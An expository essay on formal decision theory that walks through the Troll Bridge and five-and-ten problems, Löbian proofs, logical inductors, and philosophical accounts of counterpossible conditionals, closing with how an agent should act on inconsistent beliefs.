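Another reader suspected that the same argument would also prove "if A crosses, then 1 = 2", which would make it worthless. But that version fails at line 7. If PA proves this sentence and A crosses, it follows that PA proves 1 = 2, but applying Löb's theorem requires deriving 1 = 2 itself. Troll Bridge avoids this problem because U is defined to give a payoff of −10 if A crosses and PA proves a contradiction.

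Theorem X differs from the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, although both results are true because the agent doesn't take the action. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that A stays off the bridge, so the agent didn't derive X by first ruling out crossing. This follows from the properties of PA⁺, which is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". An inconsistent PA would prove that crossing yields 10, so PA⁺ proves that A crosses and that the bridge explodes. PA⁺ is consistent if PA is, so PA can't rule out that A crosses. A commenter made the same point using models, the mathematical structures in which all of PA's axioms hold. The agent crosses only in models where "PA proves a contradiction" holds, so the bridge explodes in every model where the agent crosses.

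### Which part of this is a mistake

Demski doesn't blame the agent for staying off the bridge. Proving the bridge safe would require proving that PA, the agent's own logic, is consistent, and PA can't prove that if it is consistent. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore can't cross, just as it can't take any other risk.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. One would expect the agent to be unsure, because it can prove neither that PA is consistent nor that it isn't. Instead, it has proved "if I cross, PA is inconsistent", as though crossing could make PA inconsistent.

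A commenter objected that the result depends on the last line of the agent's program, which sets its default action. If the default were to cross, A would cross without any proof, and line 3 would fail. Demski replied that a designer would then need a way to know in advance which default keeps the agent's reasoning sensible. The troll's program could also be changed to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crossed by default. The commenter then proposed an agent that tests every payoff for both actions, from the highest down, so that its default doesn't matter. Demski showed that the proof works for that agent too, and the commenter conceded the point.

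### An agent that weighs the risk

An agent that uses probabilities has less justification for refusing to cross, since it could cross as a calculated risk. Demski's second agent assigns probability 0 to sentences that PA refutes and probability 1 to sentences that PA proves. E(U | cross) is its expected payoff given that it crosses.

```
def A():
    if P("A() = cross") == 0: return "cross"     # the chicken rule
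    if P("A() = stay") == 0:  return "stay"
    if E(U | cross) > E(U | stay): return "cross"
    return "stay"
```

The first two lines keep the agent from calculating an expectation on an assumption of probability 0, which would be undefined. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. Suppose again that PA proves X and that the agent crosses. The agent is then certain of X, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and the third line can't have made it cross. It must have crossed because of the first line, so the bridge explodes. X is therefore true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and the agent stays.

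Demski notes that the agent would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, because it compares a certain loss with the 0 it gets for not crossing. The size of the loss would matter if the agent instead assigned probability p to having a good reason for crossing. With a loss of 10, crossing would be worth 10p − 10(1 − p), so the agent should cross if p is above one half. With a loss of 0.000001, it should cross if p is above about one in ten million.

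The agent may think it only 1% likely that its first line applies, but this estimate doesn't affect its decision. It has proved that it crosses only if that line applies, so on the assumption that it crosses, the probability rises to 100%. Its beliefs can all be consistent, and X is true because the agent doesn't cross, yet it passes up a payoff of 10 to avoid a trivial risk.

Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help, because the troll can also punish crossing on a tie. Demski also says that the agent needn't know every theorem of PA, as long as it respects the proofs it has found and eventually finds this one. A commenter saw a problem with this under either reading of □X. If □X means that PA proves X, a limited agent might cross because it hasn't found the proof, so the argument for line 9 fails. If □X means that the agent's own search finds the proof, the search covers only finitely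 many sentences, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski answered that the version of the theorem for limited proof lengths should work instead, but he accepted that it needs extra assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof.

Removing the chicken rule would be a poor fix, because it would again leave the agent open to spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. He calls the situation a catch-22.

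### Learning by trial and error

It seems that a few safe crossings should show the agent that crossing is safe. Demski therefore considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes explores by ignoring its estimates and picking an action at random.

Random exploration is similar to the chicken rule. A looser form of the rule makes the agent take any action whose probability it puts below some small number ε. Exploration makes the agent take every action with some small probability, using randomness from outside the agent instead of its own beliefs. The chicken rule keeps the agent's logic from ruling an action out, while exploration gives the agent experience of every action. An agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because it is a good idea, so Demski's troll punishes that too.

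The proof then runs much as before. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10 in some round, and it crosses in that round anyway. It can also prove that staying pays 0, so it didn't cross for the payoff. It was therefore exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent can prove that all this follows from the initial assumption, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing pays −10 without that assumption.

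A reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error rather than proof, can get stuck at the same bridge. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, and every crossing ends in an explosion. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses deliberately from the first round and does so safely. The logical agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses failure regardless of initial beliefs as a test of whether an example belongs with Troll Bridge. His second test is that the agent should seem to have a way to avoid the failure. A troll that punished every crossing without a record of earlier safe crossings would stop all learners, since none could build up the record, so staying away from that bridge would not be a mistake.

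Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they process more proofs. Demski also claims that an exploring agent using one might cross for a long time, collect 10 each time and apparently learn that the bridge is safe, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

*Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this claim, but part of the argument appears in a comment under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. A logical inductor sets its probabilities from the bets of many small programs called traders, much as a market sets prices. A critic asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth favoured crossing. Demski considered a version of the inductor in which the probability of a sentence jumps to 100% as soon as the theorem prover proves it. If the prover showed that crossing was bad, the rich trader would immediately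 lose its influence, whatever its earlier profits. He expected the ordinary kind of inductor to behave similarly, but said someone should check this more thoroughly.

### A market that keeps crossing

Diffractor found Demski's argument sketchy and worked through three kinds of inductor in *Passing Troll Bridge*. In its version of the problem, the agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, and the troll punishes only exploration.

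The version with the sudden jump to 100% probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard version appears able to fail too, because its budget rule limits a trader's bets only by what the trader could lose. Once a sentence has a proof, nobody can lose by buying shares in it, so the limit disappears. A trader with very little money can wait for a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then buy enough shares to outweigh all the other traders. The agent comes to believe the sentence and no longer chooses to cross. This supplies the link from "X has a proof" to "the agent acts on X" that the Löbian argument needs.

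Diffractor's modified version limits how many shares a trader can buy according to its wealth, even for proven sentences. The designer then gives one trader, the enforcer, a large fortune to bet that crossing will go well. The enforcer starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents, and will spend everything it has before the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has money, the agent expects more than 0.505 from crossing. The agent's estimate for staying settles within 0.005 of 0.5, so it crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer sell shares for at most 51 cents, and those shares pay a dollar unless the agent was exploring. These traders lose money on average, so they should never become rich enough to overwhelm the enforcer.

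The modification blocks the step from "PA proves X" to "the agent does not choose to cross". As Diffractor explains in a comment, the agent would disbelieve any proof that the bridge explodes, which is why no such proof turns up.

This result is not yet a theorem. Diffractor assumes that news of earlier rounds doesn't arrive in an order that favours explosions. The argument also needs a version of gambler's ruin, the result that a player who keeps making losing bets eventually goes broke. Diffractor is confident, but has not proved, that a poor trader making losing bets will very probably never catch up with a much richer one. The designer must also choose the enforcer well, because the method works by giving most of the money to a trader that already favours crossing.

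The modified market is technically no longer a logical inductor, because some traders could profit from it by making rapidly growing bets on sentences the prover has already settled. Diffractor says all the theorems in the original paper on logical induction still hold for the modified market, but calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects a proper solution to work without exploration.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski complains that loosening the link between proof and belief has no independent justification. Some trader can profit from a gap between what the prover has shown and what the market believes, so by the usual standards for beliefs the designer should close it. But closing it makes the agent's decisions much worse, and the bridge problem is the designer's only reason to leave it open.

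### Reading one's own act as evidence

Not everyone thinks the agent needs repair. Gurkenglas, a commenter on *Troll Bridge*, restated the first proof to make it sound reasonable. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so the bridge would blow up and it had better not cross. Every step is correct for the agent that acts only on proofs, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

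Demski accepted the paraphrase but doubted that one should reason this way about an option. He compared it to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and concludes that the queen should stay where it is. The player has treated the move as evidence of incompetence before working out what it achieves.

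Gurkenglas replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day would be right to be careful after making some stupid moves, and could plan for this in advance. Demski agreed, but still rejected the circular case, in which a move looks stupid only because bad play would follow it, and bad play would follow only because the move is stupid. He was prepared to believe that the proof-based agent's reasoning isn't circular, because the agent has a separate reason to think it would cross only if something were wrong. It never takes risks, and it can't prove the bridge safe. The agent that uses probabilities does take risks, and he found its reasoning completely wrong.

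Suppose an outside observer has read the proof-based agent's code and sees the agent walk onto the bridge. PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing yields 10. The observer should therefore conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. One commenter accepted this inference for the observer but not for an agent that is still deciding, which should consider only what its action would cause. The agent's action does not determine whether PA is consistent, even though PA's consistency determines what the agent does. Demski agreed with the commenter.

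He makes the same criticism by comparing Troll Bridge to the *smoking lesion*, a puzzle in which a lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the payoff expected given that one takes it. It seems to imply that one shouldn't smoke, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would cause the agent to cross the bridge and also cause the bridge to explode. Proof-based agents resemble evidential ones because they add "I cross" to what they know and derive what follows, as they would with an observation.

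Forbidding all inferences from an act to the proof behind it might rule out useful arguments, but one commenter's example doesn't show that it would. The commenter imagined a bridge that is safe exactly if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. The ban would rule out this argument, but the agent wouldn't need it. The bridge is by definition safe if its safety is provable, so Löb's theorem gives a proof of safety that doesn't refer to the agent.

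Another commenter defended the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. If a rolling ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense the ball controls PA's consistency too. The commenter argued that an agent that can't prove PA consistent has to allow for such a ball. Demski replied that this confuses two levels. PA proves that the ball will not both stop and keep rolling, and the agent gives this probability 0 of happening. But the agent can't rule out that a proof of a contradiction exists in PA, which is a different statement.

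The commenter also argued, more convincingly, that the theorem correctly describes the kind of program the agent is, and that an agent has not made an error if it looks for certainty about its own logic and finds none. Demski says supporters of proof-based decision theory have told him the problem is unfair, because it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls the consistency of PA here. He regards this as the crux. His case is stronger for the agent with probabilities, where one can point to the lost payoff without settling the question of control.

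Another commenter thought an agent could escape by choosing what to think about. He said he would reflect that he is generally reasonable, decide to cross, and stop thinking. Demski answered that an agent that maximizes expected payoff has to finish calculating its expectations before it can act. An agent that could stop early would have to stop very early, because the Löbian proof is short, and its estimates at that point would probably be poor.

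The commenter then suggested letting the agent return to its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof. Demski gave an example where this backfires. Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers this rule. An agent that discovers the rule and then erases that knowledge no longer knows which action earns the reward, and Omega still punishes it if it chooses wrongly.

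Demski doesn't expect such traps to be common. The one dangerous case he mentions is an alien superintelligence setting one for an AI built by humans, and this isn't high on his list of concerns. He uses the problem to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

### Judging conditionals by the length of their proofs

Eisenstat devised the problem to test one such theory, Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length separates real consequences from spurious ones. According to the conjecture, if "φ implies ψ" has a short proof, and "φ implies not-ψ" has only much longer proofs or none, then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. This fits the five-and-ten problem, where the correct conditionals have very short proofs and the spurious ones need longer ones. Demski thinks the conjecture generalizes the chicken rule.

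Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a bridge without the troll story:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". To see why, let Z be PA with the extra axioms A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0.

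1. Z proves that PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
2. Z proves that PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", since A takes action 1 only in that case.
3. Z proves that PA also proves A() = 1, by checking that proof against A's text, and therefore that PA proves U() = 10.
4. So, according to Z, both of its extra axioms are already theorems of PA, and Z is consistent if PA is.
5. From lines 1 and 4, Z proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Z is inconsistent.
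6. PA therefore refutes the two extra axioms taken together, which means that it proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0".

If PA is consistent, it does not prove the opposite, "if A() = 1, then U() ≠ 0". PA⁺ proves everything PA proves, and also that A takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. One would expect the agent to get 10 and arithmetic to stay as it is. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure which of the two would happen, but finds it surprising that a theory would imply the less plausible one with certainty.

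The example also works when both conditionals have proofs. Let A search only proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 then grows only about as fast as the number of digits in n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by tracing A's run to the end, where A takes action 2. That proof must be longer than n, because otherwise A would have found it and taken action 1. The shorter proof leads A to the wrong action, and increasing n widens the difference in length between the two proofs.

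Eisenstat traces the error to the second line of the proof, which goes from "A takes action 1" to "A's search succeeded". The inference is valid, but it runs backwards, from the action to the search that caused it. In causal models, which draw causes and effects as a network, one evaluates an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. The agent's action would then carry no information about the search or about PA. Eisenstat writes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of this cut.

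One reader kept the conjecture anyway. An agent and a different program may base their actions on the same mathematical fact. To work out what the other program does given the agent's own action, the agent has to reason from that action back to the fact. Replacing the agent's code with a fixed action wherever that code appears in the world would miss this connection, because the other program's code is different.

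## Evaluating an option the agent believes it will not take

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving what it will do before it decides. It doesn't help someone who already knows the choice and wants to know what another option would have yielded. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that always returns Low, in a world where High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. An evaluator searches for PA proofs of the form "if the program returns this option, it gets that payoff", starting with the highest payoff. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that the program gets 3 if it returns Med, and the evaluator may name Med as the best option. The same search order protects an agent that evaluates its own options only because that agent acts on the answer, whereas this program returns Low whatever the evaluator finds.

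The choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill raises the same difficulty. Suppose A takes the ten. A's text and the axioms of arithmetic then refute "A() = 5", yet anyone can see that taking the five would have paid $5. To reach that answer, a reasoner has to set aside something it knows. The methods below differ in what they set aside, and a second version of the choice brings out the differences:

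```
def U():
    bonus = 20 if B() == 5 else 0     # a cashier runs B
    return A() + bonus
```

B is A translated into another programming language, so B always returns what A returns. Taking the five therefore yields 25, and taking the ten yields only 10.

### Hiding the agent's program

The simplest method removes A's program from what the reasoner knows and treats A's output as a free variable. A commenter on the forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* wrote it out roughly like this:

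```
def A():
    def value(x):
        axioms = PA + text of U + "A() = x"     # without A's own text
        return the u for which these axioms prove "U() = u"
    return the x in {5, 10} with the highest value(x)
```

In the plain choice, where U pays out whichever bill A takes, value(5) is 5 and value(10) is 10, so A takes the ten. Both sets of axioms are consistent, because without A's text nothing conflicts with "A() = 5". The proof that led the earlier agent to take the five fails at its first step, which works out what A does after finding a certain proof, because these axioms contain no information about A's search. The method also gives the right payoffs for the program that always returns Low.

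Another commenter in the thread noted that this reintroduces a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. Because of this barrier, the reasoner in the cashier's version has B's text but no longer has A's, so it can't prove that the two outputs match. The ten looks $5 better whatever bonus B brings, so A takes it. B does the same, and the agent gets $10 instead of $25.

Adding the axiom "B() = A()" does not fix this. B's text still implies that B returns 10, so supposing "A() = 5" would again produce a contradiction. The designer would also have to hide B's text and anything else that determines B's output. That requires finding every copy of A in the world. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they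 always return the same output.

Finding exact copies would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If B behaved like that, taking the five would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 21 and taking the ten would be worth 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14. A should therefore still take the five, even though B is no longer its copy. The reasoner would need a model in which B's output depends partly on A's and partly on chance. Soares and Fallenstein say it is unclear how to build such a model from a detailed description of the physical world.

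*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes a related method. The agent numbers its decisions. For each option, it imagines a copy of itself that takes that option at the current decision and otherwise runs the same program. It then chooses the option whose copy it can prove does best. Because the copy does take the five, the agent doesn't have to suppose anything false about it. But the cashier's B is a translation of the original agent, and someone has to decide whether B changes when the agent imagines the copy in its own place. A commenter raised this difficulty by asking how the agent would calculate another agent's payoff in its position when the agent isn't confined to a single removable part of the world.

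### Replacing axioms with uncertain beliefs

A proposal from the same forum keeps the agent's knowledge of itself but makes all its beliefs uncertain, including those about arithmetic. In the example, the agent gives probability 0.99 to "I take the larger sum" and 0.9999 to "$10 exceeds $5". It treats the two beliefs as independent and multiplies probabilities to get the probability of each combination of true and false. It then supposes "I take $5" and discards the combinations that conflict with that supposition.

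| "I take the larger sum" | "$10 exceeds $5" | Before the supposition | Supposing "I take $5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.989901 | impossible |
| false | true | 0.009999 | 0.990 |
| true | false | 0.000099 | 0.010 |
| false | false | 0.000001 | impossible |

The first row is impossible because an agent that takes the larger sum doesn't take $5 when the larger sum is $10. The last row is also impossible, for a similar reason. Dividing each remaining probability by their total, 0.010098, gives the figures on the right. So if the agent took the $5, there would be only about a 1% chance that $5 was the larger sum, and the agent would almost certainly have taken the smaller one.

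The agent uses these figures only while it considers the supposition, then goes back to its original beliefs. The proposal also gives the impossible rows a tiny probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰, so that no combination has a probability of exactly zero. The agent therefore holds no statement as certain, and an explosion needs a contradiction between statements held as certain.

The result is sensible. It resembles Demski and Garrabrant's description of a person who, when asked to imagine taking the $5, predicts "I'd have to be blind!" and still sees that $5 is less than $10. The 1% does little harm here, because it would make the five look better only if the agent valued a five that exceeds ten at more than about $515.

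But the answer depends on which belief the agent trusts more. If we swap the two starting probabilities, supposing "I take $5" gives "$5 is larger" a probability of 0.99. An agent could easily have these swapped probabilities if its code were short and well tested while the payoffs came from a long calculation. It would then conclude that whatever it takes must be the better option.

Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that uncertainty need not solve the problem. People often hope it will, because an agent can't be sure that its hardware works as designed. But an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason badly about that 95%. Suppose it has a spurious proof that the ten pays 0 in this case, and in the other 5% each bill pays its face value. The agent then values the ten at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the five at 5, so it takes the five. The forum proposal can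 fail in the same way, since the agent would assign a high probability to a spurious theorem.

Doubt of some kind is nevertheless necessary for an agent that uses conditional probabilities. The probability of Q given P is

P(Q | P) = P(Q and P) / P(P).

If the agent is certain it won't take the five, then "I take the five" has probability 0, and so does "I take the five and get $5". The formula for conditional probability then gives 0/0, which is undefined. Because any number multiplied by 0 is 0, the agent's beliefs are as consistent with a payoff of a million dollars as with a payoff of $5. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knew its own source code would also know its own choice.

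A small positive probability lets the agent apply the formula, but the result can still be absurd. Suppose A is nearly certain that it takes the five and thinks it would take the ten only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If a repair costs $8, A calculates that taking the ten is worth $2 and taking the five is worth $5, so it takes the five, as it expected to. The calculation uses conditional probability correctly, but it reflects what A would learn about itself from taking the ten. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, on the assumption that it takes the best option, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

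Random exploration can give an agent experience of every option, but that experience can be misleading when someone else predicts the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. Rare, random stealing might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may overlook a single lapse. An applicant who stole regularly would not get the job. Similarly, if B copied A's usual choice but not its random ones, A would get only 5 from exploring the five and would never learn that taking it regularly yields 25.

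### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the five-and-ten problem arises because the agent uses the "if" of logic where it needs a counterfactual "if". The commenter regards this as a very specific bug and doesn't expect it to be hard to find a formal system that avoids it.

The standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, does not avoid it. Roughly, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds if Q is true in the possible worlds most like ours where P is true. If A returns 10, it does so in every possible world, because its output is a mathematical fact. "If A returned 5, the payoff would be 5" is therefore a *counterpossible*, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*,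 shows why the standard approach makes all counterpossibles true:

1. The truth of "if P were true, Q would be true" depends only on which possible worlds make P true, and on which of those also make Q true.
2. If P is impossible, no possible world makes P true. Both sets of worlds are then empty, whatever Q is, so all counterpossibles are true or all are false.
3. "If P were true, P would be true" is always true.
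4. So all counterpossibles are true.

The agent still has its original problem, because "If A returned 5, the payoff would be a million" is as true as the conditional the agent needs.

Many philosophers reject this result. Daniel Nolan gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, which is impossible with a ruler and compass. Most people would say it is false that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. To allow for this, Nolan adds *impossible worlds*, in which impossible statements can be true. Such a world can be a set of sentences that need not contain everything that follows from them. Some worlds where Hobbes succeeds then contain "the children don't care" without containing its negation.

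Nolan also suggested that every possible world is more like ours than any impossible one. Impossible worlds then make no difference to a conditional with a possible antecedent, but this leaves open which impossible worlds are most like ours. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed that the closer of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If the two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications the speaker finds obvious. Williamson doubts that counting sentences can work when both worlds contain infinitely many.

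Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide the impossible worlds into two layers to try to keep more of ordinary reasoning. Worlds in the first layer obey classical logic but violate facts about the nature of things. For example, gold has atomic number 79 by its nature, but in one of these worlds it could have atomic number 50, and we can still reason that it would be a metal. In the second layer, logic fails, and a model assigns truth values to sentences one by one, so P can be true while "P or Q" is false.

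A *selection function* picks out the relevant worlds for each antecedent, and a conditional is true if its consequent holds in all of them. In the basic system, the function may pick no worlds for an impossible antecedent, which again makes every conditional with that antecedent true. The extended system requires the function to pick at least one world.

"A() = 5" is hard to place in either layer. In a world that obeys classical logic, some axiom of arithmetic has to fail, because the axioms together imply that A returns 10, and someone must choose which one to give up. In the second layer, every axiom can stay, but the agent can no longer infer "U() = 5" from "A() = 5" and "U() = A()". Huang and Wen prove that their logic is decidable, so an algorithm can determine which formulas hold in every model. That algorithm won't calculate the payoff of taking the five, because the payoff depends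 on which selection function someone has put into the model.

### Should these conditionals all be true?

Williamson defends the standard view and argues that true counterpossibles can be informative. He accepts "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" as true, but Andrew Wiles could not have used it to shorten his proof of the theorem, because he would first have needed the proof to know that the conditional was true. Williamson compares such sentences to "every golden mountain is a valley", which most logicians accept as true because there are no golden mountains.

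Williamson's shorter paper, *Counterpossibles*, attributes the apparent counterexamples to a fallible rule of thumb that people use before they reflect. "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do" sound incompatible. Such pairs are incompatible when the antecedent is possible, but when it is impossible, both are true on the standard view.

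*Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses someone who answers 11 when asked for 5 + 7 but wrongly believes that he answered 13. Williamson's critics say that he would still have got the sum wrong if 5 + 7 were 13, since he answered 11. Williamson thinks such examples tend to fail when one thinks them through. If 5 + 7 were 13, subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1, so someone with no right answers would have one. The critics can reply that not all of the arithmetical consequences hold under the supposition, but then they need to say which ones do.

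*Counterpossible Conditionals*, by Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, argues that impossible worlds can answer several of Williamson's objections. It also discusses whether speakers should be able to swap two names for the same thing within a counterfactual. Williamson thinks they should. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so on his view whatever would happen if Hesperus exploded tonight would also happen if Phosphorus did. This principle creates a serious problem for an agent that reasons about its own output. "A()" and "10" refer to the same number in every possible world, so supposing that A() = 5 would amount to supposing that 10 = 5.

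Williamson's case is strong as an account of the English conditional. Critics usually keep the normal rules for possible antecedents and suspend them for impossible ones, and he asks how speakers could have come to use such an odd conditional. A designer has a different problem, because the agent needs to rank its options even if every conditional about the rejected ones is true. A program can treat "A()" and "10" differently because they are different text, but the designer still has to specify how, and the philosophical debate has not produced a rule for this.

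### What functional decision theory needs

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should imagine its decision function having a different output, with only the things that depend on that output changing too. In the cashier's version, supposing that the function returns 5 changes both A's choice and B's, so the five pays 25. If the agent's machine and the cashier's both happen to be pink, the supposition doesn't change their colour. The dependence doesn't have to be causal. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe would depend on the same arithmetic even if neither was copied from the other.

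Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that functional decision theory lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and that this is its main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But those mathematicians don't know which one is contradictory, whereas an agent that has proved what it will output and then considers a different output is reasoning from a premise it has already disproved, much like someone reasoning from "7 is even".

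Their other reply is better. The agent doesn't need a theory of all impossible suppositions, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change with the agent's output. They also treat the imagined situations as tools for calculation, not as beliefs. A contradiction in an imagined situation would therefore not make the agent's beliefs inconsistent, though it could still make the calculation useless.

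Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* how an agent could derive a contradiction by supposing that it takes an option it will not take. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the agent reasons the same way, supposing that it takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem implies that the closed box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

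Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain probabilities in the usual sense. Presumably the agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while it supposes that its function returns 5. But the axioms imply that the function doesn't return 5, and a probability function can't assign 1 to the axioms and 0 to something that follows from them. In the forum proposal with uncertain beliefs, the agent avoids this problem by doubting that $10 exceeds $5. Schwarz would not welcome that solution, since he thinks nothing can be safely assumed about an agent that is no longer sure whether 0 = 1.

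He also asks whether an agent that imagines a different output in one decision may hold its other decisions fixed. Suppose the function returns 10 in today's choice and in a different choice tomorrow. If the agent can't hold tomorrow's output fixed when it imagines a different one today, it could choose the five today because of the advantages of a different act in tomorrow's problem.

### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

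Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", where A is one of the options. Some possible agents take the five, so this supposition does not contradict mathematics.

A program can express the suggestion by separating two facts. "A returns 10" is a mathematical fact that holds in every possible world, while "the program running here is A" is an ordinary fact about a machine that could have been running something else. The reasoner drops the second fact and supposes that the program running here returns 5. It keeps all of arithmetic and A's text, and concludes that taking the five pays $5 in the plain choice.

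In the cashier's version, the answer depends on how B was made. If the cashier makes B by translating whatever program the agent runs, a program that took the five would have produced a B that took the five, so the five pays 25. If someone wrote B independently, B would still return 10, and the five would pay only 5. The agent would then take the ten and get 10, although B always does what A does and taking the five would have paid 25.

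In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea, that the agent should ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object that a predictor predicts the agent's actual function, so the agent would have to imagine every predictor expecting that function to behave like the new one, which again supposes something impossible. The objection is right about an independent copy, but if this particular agent had used a different function, a predictor that examined the agent would have examined a different program.

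Schwarz thinks ignoring independent copies may be an advantage. In his *Procreation* example, a man knows that having a child would make his life miserable, but he values existing even in misery. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, so it recommends that he have a child. If he instead supposes that he himself is the kind of person who remains childless, his father's decision does not change and he can avoid the misery.

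Under this suggestion, the designer must still choose a substitute program. One program that takes the $5 might be identical to A except in this decision, another might always take the smaller sum, and a third might be A after damage from a cosmic ray. All three get the same $5 today, but their later prospects might be very different if an employer were watching. Schwarz offers the supposition as an alternative but gives no procedure for choosing the program.

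### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it must know | What it can get wrong | Is there an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's program | Every place where the agent's output affects the world | Treats an unrecognized copy as fixed | Yes, if the designer marks those places; no general one for finding copies |
| Use uncertain beliefs | A probability for each belief and how the beliefs depend on each other | May doubt the payoffs before itself, or take an unusual choice as a sign of damage | Yes for a short list of beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee sensible payoffs |
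| Use impossible worlds | Which impossible worlds matter for each option | Makes the payoff depend on an arbitrary choice of worlds | Yes for checking what follows in every model; none for choosing the worlds |
| Suppose a different kind of agent | Which program to substitute and what its presence would have caused | Ignores copies that arose independently | Yes, if the designer supplies the substitute and a causal model |

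A designer who writes the world program by hand can use the first method and mark each place where the agent's choice enters. According to Demski and Garrabrant, dividing the world into the agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent goes, is most of the work of evaluating its options. We make this division without noticing when we look at the five-and-ten problem from outside and try different agents in it. An agent inside the world can't observe how the payoff would vary with its choice, because it makes only one.

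## Acting when the agent's own beliefs are inconsistent

An agent that supposes it takes the five can drop the supposition once it has compared the payoffs. When two of its permanent beliefs contradict each other, it has no supposition to drop, and it still has to act. Suppose a program looks after a pump and stores four beliefs:

- p: the inlet valve is open (from a sensor)
- not-p: the inlet valve is not open (from the maintenance log)
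- q: the pump is running
- if q then r: if the pump is running, its motor needs cooling

The program should conclude r and start the fan. Its conflicting beliefs about the valve are irrelevant to r, but in classical logic they let it derive not-r as well.

### What follows from the beliefs and what the program derives

Let the program also store two correct payoffs: action 1 pays 2 and action 2 pays 6. If it searches for proofs with the classical rules, four lines are enough to mislead it:

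1. The valve is open. (stored)
2. The valve is open, or action 1 pays 10. (from line 1)
3. The valve is not open. (stored)
4. Action 1 pays 10. (from lines 2 and 3)

A program that stops here takes action 1 and gets 2. Searching longer does not help, because the same lines also prove a payoff of 99 or 999,999 for either action. If the program keeps the highest payoff it has proved, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem did, it ends up with the largest number that fits into a proof of the permitted length. It can prove that payoff for both actions, so it takes whichever action it proved it for first.

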